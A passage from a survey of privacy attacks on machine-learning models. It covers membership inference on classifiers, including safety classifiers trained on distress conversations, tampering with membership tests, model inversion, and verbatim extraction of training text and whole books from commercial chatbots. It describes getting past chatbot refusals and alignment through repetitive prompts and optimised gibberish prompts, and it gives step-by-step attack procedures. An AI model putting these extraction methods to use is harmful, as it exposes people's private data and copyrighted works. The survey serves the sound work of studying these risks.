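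*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) makes a more accurate copy of the target model by choosing informative queries, then runs the boundary search offline on any number of records. The target models had memorised nearly all their training data. With 100,000 queries to the Location model, attacking the copy inferred membership with 88.3 percent accuracy, compared with 88.7 percent for attacking the target directly. On the Purchase model, the copy needed a million queries to match the direct attack's accuracy of about 85 percent. With 100,000 queries, its accuracy was 68 percent, about the same as the 67 percent that the baseline formula gives for sending each record to the target once.

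If a direct attack takes 2,500 queries per record, copying the model with a million queries saves queries only after 400 records. Copying therefore suits someone checking a whole patient list rather than one patient.

Training several models on the same data can also make the attack easier. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attacker who sends 30 noisy copies of a picture to separate models that predict gender, race and age. Another classifier then uses the stability of all their labels to predict whether the picture was in the training data.

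Some services do the boundary search for the attacker. They return an explanation with each label, often because customers or regulators want reasons for a decision. One kind, a counterfactual explanation, is an altered version of the record that would have received a different label, such as a loan application with a higher income. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, November 2026) measures the distance between the original and the altered version.

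Another common explanation, LIME, fits a small linear model to the target's behaviour around the record and reports the linear model's weights. The attacker can put these weights into the distance formula for a linear classifier, |w·x + b| / ||w||, adjusting b so that the boundary lies where the predicted probability is 0.5. With either explanation, the attacker needs one query per record.

With counterfactual explanations, the attack was right about membership up to 95 percent of the time on Purchase and 82 percent on Texas. A missing explanation can also hint at membership. One method found a counterfactual for 98.9 percent of non-members on Purchase but only 88.7 percent of members, probably because members were too far from the boundary for its search to reach. Hamdache and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC, which don't show how many people an attacker could identify while raising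 very few false alarms.

This attack needs about 30 to 100 records whose membership the attacker already knows, but no shadow models. A partner who contributed some of the training data or someone with a leaked sample would have such records. The attacker uses them to set the distance threshold and to find out which side of it members are on, because in some tests members were closer to the boundary than non-members. With only two known records, the attack chose the wrong side.

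| Attack | Queries per record | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | None |
| Boundary distance (Choquette-Choo and colleagues) | About 2,500 | Similar data and a shadow model |
| Boundary distance (Li and Zhang) | About 2,500 | Measuring 100 random images |
| OSLO | 1 | 25,000 similar pictures and several trained models |
| DHAttack | 30 to 50 | 20,000 similar pictures, 20,000 queries and 256 shadow models |
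| LoMime | 0 | 150 to 1,000 similar records and 100,000 to 1 million queries |
| XposedMIA | 1, answered with an explanation | 30 to 100 records of known membership |

None of this preparation helps much if training has barely moved the boundary. Hamdache and colleagues tried three counterfactual methods on Adult, where the model performed about as well on new records as on its training data, and all three were right between 49 and 51 percent of the time. DHAttack also weakened on a traffic-sign model whose training accuracy was only 7 points above its test accuracy, finding 0.16 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

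## How far a membership verdict can be trusted

A membership attack's true-positive and false-positive rates describe its performance on records whose status the researchers already know. Someone testing a record of unknown status needs to know how likely it is that the model trained on that record, given a positive result. That probability depends partly on facts outside the model, such as how many of the candidates are members and who supplied the record.

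### Conversations that a safety classifier finds hard

Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers to check conversations for dangerous requests and, increasingly, for signs that a user is in distress. A classifier has to be trained on examples of people in crisis to recognise them. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha et al., 2026) tests whether such classifiers reveal which conversations they were trained on.

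The researchers fine-tuned four open language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to label text safe or unsafe. Some of the classifiers judged single prompts, and others judged whole conversations or several conversations from one user. For the distress classifiers, the unsafe examples came from crowd-sourced emotional-support chats and therapy transcripts, and the safe ones came from ordinary chatbot logs. All the data were already public, and the researchers describe the longer conversations as synthetic. Each distress classifier had only 800 training examples, probably far fewer than a commercial one would have.

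The attacker in this study has the candidate conversation and knows its correct label. They send it to the classifier unaltered, so the attack involves no adversarial sample. The classifier returns its confidence in each label. The attacker can already read about the person's distress in the text. From a positive result, they also learn that the company kept the conversation and trained on it, which may also confirm that the conversation is genuine.

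The main attack is a simple version of LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker compares the target's confidence in the correct label with that of a reference model, which trained on similar data without the candidate:

score = log(target's confidence) − log(reference model's confidence)

Suppose a conversation is clearly about self-harm, and the target gives the correct label a confidence of 0.99 while the reference model gives it 0.98. The score, which is the natural log of the ratio of the two confidences, is 0.01, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the target trained on the conversation. For an ambiguous conversation, the confidences might be 0.95 and 0.55, for a score of 0.55. Because the reference model is much less confident, the target's confidence probably comes from having trained on that conversation.

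Hughes and colleagues therefore pick out ambiguous conversations before attacking. They train a third model on separate data and keep, for each label, the candidates for which this model gives the correct label the lowest probability. They describe these as near the decision boundary, but the rule also selects conversations that the third model confidently mislabels, which may be far on the wrong side of it. The method is compatible with the finding that overfitted models place their training records far from the boundary, since training on an ambiguous record can change its position a lot, while a clear record would be far from the boundary even if the model hadn't trained on it.

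Selecting ambiguous records raised the AUC in every setting, by 0.02 to 0.22. In a separate test on Reddit posts about depression and other conditions, it raised the AUC from 0.61–0.65 to 0.87. In the headline result, on a distress classifier, the attack identified 19 percent of the training conversations labelled as showing distress, at a 5 percent false-positive rate. The researchers say this is 3.5 times as many as standard attacks found.

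That comparison is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where LiRA without selection reaches almost the same figure, 18.9 percent, against one of the distress classifiers. The selected sets had only 20 examples per label. If the headline figure comes from sets of that size, it represents about four members found and one false alarm in each test. A rate measured on selected records also doesn't apply to the members left out, most of whom are harder to identify.

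The classifier's owner might try to remove the vulnerable conversations before training, but a filter for unusual content would probably miss them. Hughes and colleagues found no significant sign that these conversations stand out in language models' numerical representations of text. The owner could find them with a third model, as the attacker does, but removing them would discard the hard cases that the classifier most needs to learn. Copying scarce examples to balance the training data made the attack more effective, raising its average AUC on selected records by 0.11 to 0.14, whereas adding paraphrases lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10.

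Adding random noise to the classifier's raw scores, before they become confidences, weakened the attack somewhat. Small amounts reduced the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. More noise reduced the AUC for the smallest model from 0.87 to 0.70. A 5-point reduction from 0.87 would still leave a strong attack, and repeated queries might undo some of the protection. If the service draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can reduce the noise about tenfold by sending the same conversation 100 times and averaging the scores.

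### What a positive result proves about one person

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 19 percent flags 19 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 19 of the 514 flagged conversations, or about 4 percent, were in the training data.

If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of positives that are right is

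p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to the headline figures. The last column shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be for 95 percent of positives to be right, if the attack still found 19 percent of members.

| Candidates who are members | Positives that are right | False-positive rate needed for 95% |
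|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.01% |

When Hughes and colleagues explain their measure, they make the easy mistake of confusing the false-positive rate with the share of positives that are wrong. They describe the 5 percent as a share of the flagged candidates, which would mean that 95 percent of positives are right, whatever the mix of candidates.

The same correction applies to attacks that look much more precise. OSLO's precision of 96 percent came from a test in which half the candidates were members. If one in a hundred candidates were a member, about 20 percent of those it identified as members would actually be members.

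An attacker who already has other evidence of membership can be more confident in a positive result. A positive result from the attack on the distress classifier multiplies the odds of membership by 19/5, or 3.8, whatever the odds were before. Someone who picks a conversation at random from a large collection might start at odds of 1 to 99. Someone who knows that the company used most of its flagged conversations from a certain week, and that the candidate dates from that week, might already be fairly sure before running the attack.

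A negative result is even less reliable. The attack misses 81 percent of members, so if half the candidates are members, 46 percent of those that test negative are members too. A company that has promised to delete someone's data therefore can't use a negative result to show that its model was never trained on that data.

To be 95 percent confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester needs roughly 30,000 non-members without a single false positive. Tests with 20 non-members per label can't distinguish a rate of 0.01 percent from one of 5 percent.

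### The case that membership inference is a weak threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference attacks rarely threaten anyone's privacy in realistic conditions. They count a disclosure as a genuine threat only if it tells the attacker something new and leaves no reasonable doubt, so that the person cannot plausibly deny it.

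They then argue that membership inference can almost never reveal a confidential attribute with certainty. Suppose an attacker knows that a woman is 52 and lives in a certain town, and wants to know her diagnosis. The attacker tests a record with her age, her town and "diabetes", and the test indicates that the record was in the training data. If the training data cover only part of the population, the record may belong to another 52-year-old from the town. The attacker can be certain only if the data cover everyone and contain no record with the same age and town but a different diagnosis, and in that case the woman's membership was never secret.

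The review adds four requirements for the attack itself:

- The target model is not badly overfitted. Its accuracy on new data may be at most 10 points below its accuracy on training data.
- The model is good enough for someone to use, with accuracy within 5 percent of the best published result.
- The attack makes almost no false positives, and at least 95 percent of its positives are right when 10 percent of candidates are members.
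- The attack is affordable. Needing two or more extra models counts as a high cost.

Jebreel and colleagues applied these requirements to 13 well-known attacks, which other researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Among the combinations with enough information to check, only 10 of 37 used a model that was not badly overfitted, and only 12 of 50 used a competitive model. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 combinations, and 8 of the 13 attacks required a lot of computation. No combination met all four requirements. One attack on handwritten digits met all but the computation requirement, but it identified only one member.

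They conclude that researchers who use membership inference to measure privacy overestimate the danger, and that model owners may then sacrifice accuracy for protection they don't need. They also suggest that regulators could consider relaxing their rules for predictive models.

The criticism of the experiments is largely fair. Many researchers attacked models that no one would deploy, and tested the attacks on pools in which half the candidates were members. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They ran LiRA against a CIFAR-10 model trained on unaltered pictures, which was 76.6 percent accurate on new ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack found 19.6 percent of members. When they varied the training pictures with a combination of standard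 methods, such as cropping and mirroring, accuracy rose to 89.2 percent and the attack found only 0.18 percent of members, not much more than guessing would.

But an attack can do harm without working on most people. Rahmani and colleagues, following LiRA's developers, argue that learning specific details about a small part of the population violates privacy, while learning very little about everyone usually does not. The review's tables include attacks that identify a few members with great confidence. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, LiRA found 2.2 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent. By the formula above, about 96 percent of its positives would be right even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member. The model's accuracy on new pictures was 10 points below its training accuracy, just within the review's limit for overfitting.

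That experiment fails the review's test because of the model's accuracy and the amount of computation the attack needs, but both requirements are debatable. The model was 90 percent accurate, against a published record of 99.5 percent, but many organisations use models well below the record. The computation needed to train extra models depends on their size. Hughes and colleagues trained their quickest safety classifier in eight minutes on one graphics processor, so an attacker could train many classifiers like that.

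The argument about attributes also doesn't cover datasets that are sensitive as a whole, such as the records of an addiction clinic, where Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership can itself violate privacy. An attacker who holds a scan or a long conversation that could only come from one person can rule out a matching record from someone else. Harm doesn't require certainty either. An employer who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an applicant attended the clinic may reject them, and the applicant may never get a chance to deny it.

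According to the review, an attack may flag different records when researchers retrain a model from a different random start, which casts further doubt on its reliability. This makes it hard for an owner to predict who is at risk. The positives may still be correct, because a model may memorise a record in one training run and not in another. An attacker usually cares only about the version the company released.

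The review makes a good case that average attack scores shouldn't be used to measure the danger to a typical person in a large, varied dataset, but it doesn't justify telling the few people whom an attack can confidently identify that they are not at risk.

### Altered files that look like members

The calculations above assume that nobody has tampered with the test. That is reasonable when an attacker runs the test in secret, but not when the result is evidence in a dispute, for example over whether a company trained on copyrighted pictures, and one side benefits from a positive result. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a picture that was never in the training data can be altered so that a membership test classifies it as a member.

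This attack moves an input away from the decision boundary, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack moves it across. In the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10, moving the point (2, 1.5) to (2.6, 2.3) increases its distance to the boundary from 0.4 to 1.4 and raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.999. The classifier's label stays correct, but a membership test with a distance threshold of 1 now wrongly identifies the point as a member. For images, Gao and colleagues use the model's weights to find small changes that raise its confidence in the correct label, repeating the calculation up to 100 times.

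One experiment used equal numbers of training-set members and altered non-members, with no pixel value changed by more than 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a membership test based only on the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.63 before the changes and 0.05 afterwards, so an altered non-member scored higher for membership than a real member about 95 percent of the time.

LiRA was harder to fool, probably because the changes also made its comparison models more confident. Its AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10, but on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar pictures, it fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The changes were designed only to raise the target's confidence, so changes designed specifically against LiRA might be more effective.

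An examiner can sometimes detect the fraud. Further small changes to the altered pictures tend to have little effect on the model's error, and this flatness distinguished the pictures from real members with an AUC of 0.91. An examiner without the weights could estimate the flatness by repeatedly querying the model's confidence, which gave a detection AUC of about 0.82. When Gao and colleagues adjusted the alterations to hide this sign, the detection AUC fell to 0.59, but the pictures then hardly fooled LiRA.

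If a photographer accuses a company of training on a private photograph and supplies the file, a positive result is therefore weak evidence on its own. The examiner should get the original from a source that the photographer doesn't control, or at least a copy that someone else stored before the company released the model. The photographer could not have used the model's weights to alter such a copy. Gao and colleagues, who tested their method only on images, acknowledge that it fails if the examiner has the original.

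### Training data that make the test fail

Checking the file doesn't help if someone has tampered with the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants text on the web that a company later collects. The attack is causative, but it is meant to make a membership test give wrong answers about chosen texts, not to make the model misbehave.

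Whether a text counts as a member depends on what counts as a copy. One definition requires an exact match. Another accepts any training text that shares a run of seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the text in question. The attacker exploits the difference between this definition and what the test actually measures, which is how training has affected the model:

- To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a real copy and replaces tokens until it no longer counts as one. They choose the replacements so that the language model's internal response stays close to its response to the original.
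- To make a member look like a non-member, the attacker starts with unrelated text and changes it just enough to count as a copy. This text then takes the place of the real copy in the training data.

Mangaokar and colleagues tried this on language models that they fine-tuned on about 100,000 passages. They planted ten texts for each non-member and one for each member. On one dataset, under the seven-token definition, the best ordinary test compared the target with another model and had an AUC of 0.647. Poisoning lowered its AUC to 0.089, so it ranked non-members above members about 91 percent of the time. Across four definitions of a copy, five tests and two datasets, poisoning almost always pushed the AUC below 0.5.

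A more accurate test may be easier to turn against its user. Define a test's advantage as the average score it gives members minus the average it gives non-members. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that

advantage with poisoning + advantage without poisoning ≤ δ

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a test with an advantage of 0.3 on clean data has an advantage of −0.3 or worse on poisoned data. The test is good because it responds strongly to what a copy does to the model, and the attacker has found something else that does the same.

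Outside a laboratory, making a non-member look like a member is easier than hiding a real member. An author who wants to bring a baseless copyright claim only has to get extra texts into the training data, perhaps by posting them on public websites. Hiding a real member requires replacing the existing copy, and probably every other copy that the company might collect. The experiments used fine-tuned language models, on which membership tests were weak to begin with, so they don't show how well the method would work against image or medical classifiers.

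For a court or an auditor, the training data are better evidence than a membership test. An examiner who can search the data can apply whichever definition of a copy the dispute requires, and may notice planted texts that read strangely. If the company can't or won't produce the data, a positive test result may be a good reason to demand them, but it doesn't establish that the company used the work.

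## Recovering the contents of training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. Other attackers start without the record and try to recover its contents. Researchers call this extraction, reconstruction or inversion, but the results they describe with these words differ widely in how much they expose. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), inversion can target single samples, classes or whole distributions. Separating the results into four kinds helps in judging a leak.

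| What the attacker recovers | Example | Does it reproduce a training record? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden attribute of a known person | A patient's genetic marker, inferred from age and drug dose | No |
| A typical image of a class | A generic picture of a ship | No |
| A close likeness of one record | A slightly blurred copy of one patient's scan | Approximately |
| A verbatim record | An email signature, with the phone number intact | Yes |

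### Hidden attributes and class averages

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on the patient's genes. They attacked a linear model by combining it with other information to infer sensitive attributes such as genetic markers, as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes.

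Suppose, for example, that a model predicts the weekly dose in milligrams as 50 − 0.25 × age − 10g, where g is the number of copies of a gene variant (0, 1 or 2). For a 60-year-old, the formula becomes 35 − 10g. An attacker who knows that this patient takes about 25 milligrams can work out that g is 1.

The objection is that this works equally well on patients whose records the model never saw, because the variant lowers the dose for anyone who carries it. The attacker has used a medical fact that the model makes convenient to look up. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing measure, counterfactual memorisation, that makes the distinction between learning a general fact and memorising a record precise. It is a model's average performance on a record when the record is in the training data, minus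 its average when the record is not. For a three-number formula fitted to thousands of patients, the difference would be close to zero. The patient may still object to a stranger knowing their genes, but deleting their record from the training data wouldn't have prevented that.

Fredrikson and colleagues followed this in 2015 with an attack on face recognition. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), they recovered recognisable images of faces using only a model's confidence values. Each class in a face recogniser is one person, so even a typical image of the class shows what that person looks like. In most other classifiers, a class covers many people or objects, and a typical image shows only what they have in common.

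A reconstructed image may reveal little about any one training record. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a way to audit training labels and tests whether an attacker could reconstruct a training picture from the audit's output. The reconstructions looked typical of the picture's class but were no closer to the original than the average of all the pictures in that class. Their similarity to the original was 12.4 decibels, compared with 12.6 for the average (higher is closer). Both figures correspond to a typical error of nearly a quarter of the full brightness range.

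A typical image can still be sensitive if the class is small or unusual. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a medical classifier whose typical image for a disease shows a rare condition. If the class contains only three patients, their average image might resemble each of them.

### Inversion as a search

In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that the model scores highest for a chosen class. On its own, this search often gives useless results. In the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10, confidence in "positive" keeps rising as a and b grow, so the search moves towards points such as (40, 50), which may resemble no real patient. In a deep network, the same search over raw pixels tends to produce unrealistic images.

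Modern attacks therefore search only among realistic images. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z), on public photographs of other people. The attacker then looks for the z that minimises

−log P(y | G(z)) + λ × (penalty for unrealistic images)

where P(y | G(z)) is the target's confidence that the picture shows person y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A confidence of 0.5 gives a first term of 0.69, and a confidence of 0.99 gives 0.01. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) still describes this as the standard framework.

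The generator supplies most of the picture. It has learned what skin, eyes and hair look like from images of other people, and the target model only guides it towards one face. A sharp, realistic image is therefore no evidence that the attack recovered anything about the targeted person.

### Inversion from labels alone

Calculating which way to change z is easy with the weights and harder with confidence scores alone. With hard labels, small changes to z usually leave the answer unchanged and so give no direction at all. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, solved this by using the decision boundary as something to move away from. They assumed that the most representative images of a class lie near its centre, far from any boundary. Their search works like this:

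1. Generate random faces until the target model gives one of them the label of the person under attack.
2. Pick 32 random points on a small sphere around that face's z, generate a picture from each, and query the labels.
3. If some pictures get a different label, average their directions and move z the opposite way. Undo the move if the new picture loses the target label.
4. If all 32 keep the label, make the sphere 30 percent larger and repeat from step 2. Stop when no larger sphere fits inside the class.

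The two-feature classifier shows why this works. On a circle of radius 1 around (2, 1.5), the points to the right and above are positive, while those to the left and below are negative. Moving away from the two negative points means moving in the direction (1, 1), roughly straight away from the boundary. HopSkipJump estimates the same direction but uses it to find the nearest boundary point, whereas Kahla's search uses it to move into the interior.

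Kahla and colleagues tested the attack on face recognisers, using a generator trained on pictures of people other than the targets. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate classifier, trained on the private photographs, recognised the right person. The attack succeeded for 76 percent of targets on CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs), 66 percent on Pubfig83 and 36 percent on FaceScrub. The best earlier attack, which needs the model's weights, succeeded for 82, 62 and 48 percent, respectively.

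Success depended heavily on distance from the boundary. On CelebA, the success rate was 23 percent for images around which only the smallest sphere fitted. It rose to 72 percent when the sphere was 3.7 times as large, a size that the search reached for every target. The rate fell again at the largest sizes, though the search reached those for few targets.

The attack also depends on suitable public pictures. Success on CelebA fell from 76 to 46 percent when the generator was trained on a different collection of faces. The attack also takes many queries, which Kahla and colleagues put at 10,000 to 16,000 per person. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, counted about 18 million queries for a whole CelebA experiment, including those needed to find the starting faces. That is about 60,000 per person if the experiment had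 300 targets, as in the original study.

Later attacks first turn the labels into something more informative. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimate confidence scores from distances to the boundary, then train a network to turn scores back into records. Nguyen and colleagues train a copy of the target on its labels and invert the copy, whose weights they have. Training the copy on public photographs labelled by the target succeeded only 6 percent of the time, because some private identities resembled few of the people in the photographs. Training a generator alongside the copy, so that the generator could produce faces for every identity, raised this to 42 percent. With a stronger inversion method and several copies, they reached 94 percent on CelebA, using 30 percent fewer queries than Kahla's attack, which reached 74 percent in the same test.

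*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes another successor, which uses the labels to train a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, to produce representative pictures of each person. Label-only attacks need at least one starting picture that gets the target's label, and finding one for every person in a large system may be impractical. In *From Head to Tail* (2025), the attacker therefore sends a limited set of generated faces and concentrates on the people whose labels come up most often. This suits only an attacker who doesn't need a particular person's face.

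### Reconstructions that are adversarial samples

The success rates above rely on a separate classifier to evaluate whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this evaluating classifier is unreliable, because it has the same task and training data as the target model and tends to make the same mistakes. An attack that searches for the image with the highest confidence under the target can find one that fools the target without resembling the person, and that image will often fool the evaluating classifier too.

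To test this, they took reconstructions that didn't look like the person under attack. In one setup, the judging classifier still identified 89 percent of them as that person. When they paired photographs of strangers with randomly chosen identities, it made the same mistake less than 1 percent of the time. The failed reconstructions are adversarial samples in the wide sense, because the classifier identifies them as someone they don't resemble.

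Ho and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images, compare reconstructions with real photographs. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns group the reconstructions by Gemini's verdict and show how many in each group the usual classifier accepted.

| Attack | Success by classifier | Success by Gemini | Likenesses that the classifier accepted | Failures that the classifier accepted |
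|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on FaceScrub (needs weights) | 91 | 28 | 95 | 90 |
| IFGMI on FaceScrub, with a generator trained on artworks (needs weights) | 73 | 2 | 91 | 72 |
| PLGMI on CelebA (needs weights) | 99 | 74 | 98 | 99 |
| Kahla and colleagues on CelebA (labels only) | 81 | 73 | 82 | 79 |

In three of the four rows, the classifier accepted failures at about the same rate as likenesses, so its result for any one picture is nearly useless. Kahla's overall rate dropped by only 8 points because the classifier also rejected some good likenesses, which partly offset the failures it accepted.

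Gemini also makes mistakes. In two checks against human judgement, it accepted 15 and 23 percent of the images that people judged to be failures. In one of them, it also accepted 95 percent of the images judged to be likenesses. If the same error rates applied to every attack, Kahla's 73 percent would really be about 70 percent, but PPA's 28 percent would be between 8 and 17 percent.

The label-only attack therefore still works fairly well after the correction, and an attacker can apparently learn what most of these people look like from hard labels alone. The 94 percent that Nguyen and colleagues report needs more caution, because it comes from the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues criticise. Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to compare their reconstructions with Kahla's, and people chose Nguyen's 64 percent of the time, which shows an improvement but not how many of the faces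 were recognisable.

These results show that an inversion succeeds only when the classifier correctly identifies the person in the image. A misclassified image contains little or nothing of the person's appearance, which contradicts the popular claim that misclassified adversarial samples expose training data. Even a successful inversion gives the attacker a likeness of the person, not a copy of any photograph in the training data.

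### Verbatim text from language models

Language models can reproduce individual training records word for word. They generate text one token at a time and don't predict a label that could be right or wrong, so the nearest equivalent of a misclassification is abnormal output, such as when a chatbot stops doing its task and produces unrelated text.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form, and an attacker has extracted it if the model produces it. A model can therefore memorise a text that nobody manages to extract.

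In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had produced a billion tokens. To find which passages came from training data, they built a 9-terabyte collection of internet text from four published training sets and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

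The minimum length rules out coincidental matches. In the 2023 preprint of this work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues looked for overlaps between the largest training sets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at 50 to be safe.

The open models each produced between about 110,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences. Their output was ordinary text, so extraction doesn't require a malfunction. In the preprint's test on one model, GPT-Neo 6B, prompting with random snippets extracted about 35 percent of the sequences that the model was known to complete when given the preceding text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need part of the original text as a prompt.

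The chatbot version of GPT-3.5 seemed much safer, because only 0.02 percent of its output matched the collection, compared with 0.85 percent for a similar model without the chatbot training. Nasr and colleagues then found repetitive tasks that the chatbot began correctly but later abandoned, producing unrelated text instead. Most of this text was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data. The rate of memorised output rose about 150-fold, and $200 of queries yielded 27,171 different training passages. These included the contact details of dozens of people and an exact bitcoin address, a random string that no model could plausibly produce by chance.

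The abnormal output was a sign that the chatbot training had stopped working. This output didn't cause the leak, since the related model without that training produced memorised text while working normally. The method worked better on some models than on others. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, $113 of queries yielded only 23 passages. The original version of the attack no longer works on ChatGPT.

A second attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and extracted training text in more than 23 percent of attempts. It could also target particular documents, such as news articles. This attack is only partly exploratory, because the attacker fine-tunes a private copy of the model. However, the attacker has no influence over the earlier training, which is the source of the extracted text.

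The search for matches undercounts leaks because the collection doesn't contain everything that OpenAI trained on. It also misses the most sensitive leaks, because a passage counts only if it appears in a public collection. None of the 27,171 passages therefore proves that the model revealed an otherwise secret text. Nasr and colleagues show that the model stores exact passages and that an outsider can extract them. Whether an outsider could also extract a private document presumably depends on how often it appeared in training, since extraction becomes easier with repetition and model size, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises.

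### Whole books

Later researchers extracted far longer texts. Cooper reports that he and his colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, to reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a short opening. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried the same with four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more, then measured how much of the book the output contained, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

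They recovered 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3, and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they had to get past the models' refusals.

These are the best results, and the researchers chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, which they had reason to think would be easy to extract. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the study doesn't show how the newer ones would behave. It does show that a commercial model can store a complete book and that its safeguards may not prevent someone from extracting it.

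Some higher estimates of memorisation are less reliable. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of certain books. The paper counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could match a phrase by rearranging words it had just received. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper reported coverage of between 20 and 51 percent although no attempt had reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

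The missing check is a negative control, which means running the same procedure on books published after the model was trained. Anything it finds in those books must be a false positive. Without that false-positive rate, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is memorisation. Cooper is a co-author of the competing studies of books, but the argument about five-word matches doesn't depend on who makes it. He also accepts that some of the disputed results are real, including a passage of about 460 consecutive words.

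### The compression test

A fixed minimum length doesn't deal with prompts that contain the answer. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat a 60-token paragraph, it will probably produce a 60-token match, whether or not it has seen the paragraph before. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore compare the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly:

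compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

One test counts a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio of its length to the length of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. For example, if the shortest prompt for a 30-token sentence has 6 tokens, the ratio is 30/6 = 5, so the sentence counts as memorised. A request to repeat the sentence has to include all 30 tokens and perhaps 4 more for the instruction. That gives a ratio of 30/34, or 0.88, which isn't evidence of memorisation.

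The prompts usually look like gibberish, because an algorithm builds them. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to make the target text more likely. It then tries again with one token fewer if it succeeded, or five more if it failed. The adjustment method comes from research on getting past models' refusals and needs the model's weights. A high ratio is evidence of memorisation, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because the search may miss the shortest prompt.

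Optimising the prompt makes the test harder to evade than asking for the text directly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused ordinary requests for one. A few optimised tokens still made it produce the quotation exactly, so the instruction had hidden the text without removing it from the weights.

The threshold of 1 is questionable because ordinary language is also compressible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each prompt token carries at most 15 bits. If a model needs only 4 bits per token to encode ordinary English, a 30-token sentence it has never seen requires about 120 bits. In theory, 8 well-chosen prompt tokens could supply these, giving a ratio of 3.75 without any memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues found low ratios for text posted online after a model's training, so their search apparently doesn't find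 such efficient prompts. But a better search might, and they suggest that the threshold could instead depend on how far an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. They also exclude predictable sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a short instruction can produce without memorisation.

The test suits an author or auditor who has both the text and the model's weights. An attacker looking for an unknown record can't use it, because the search needs the exact text as its target.

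## Copying a model's behaviour and inferring its design

Some attackers want the model itself rather than its training data. Collecting data and training a model are expensive, so a competitor may prefer to copy one that already works. A spammer may want a copy of a filter to practise on in private. Both can send inputs to the target model and train a new model on its answers, but they need different kinds of copy.

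### Accuracy and fidelity

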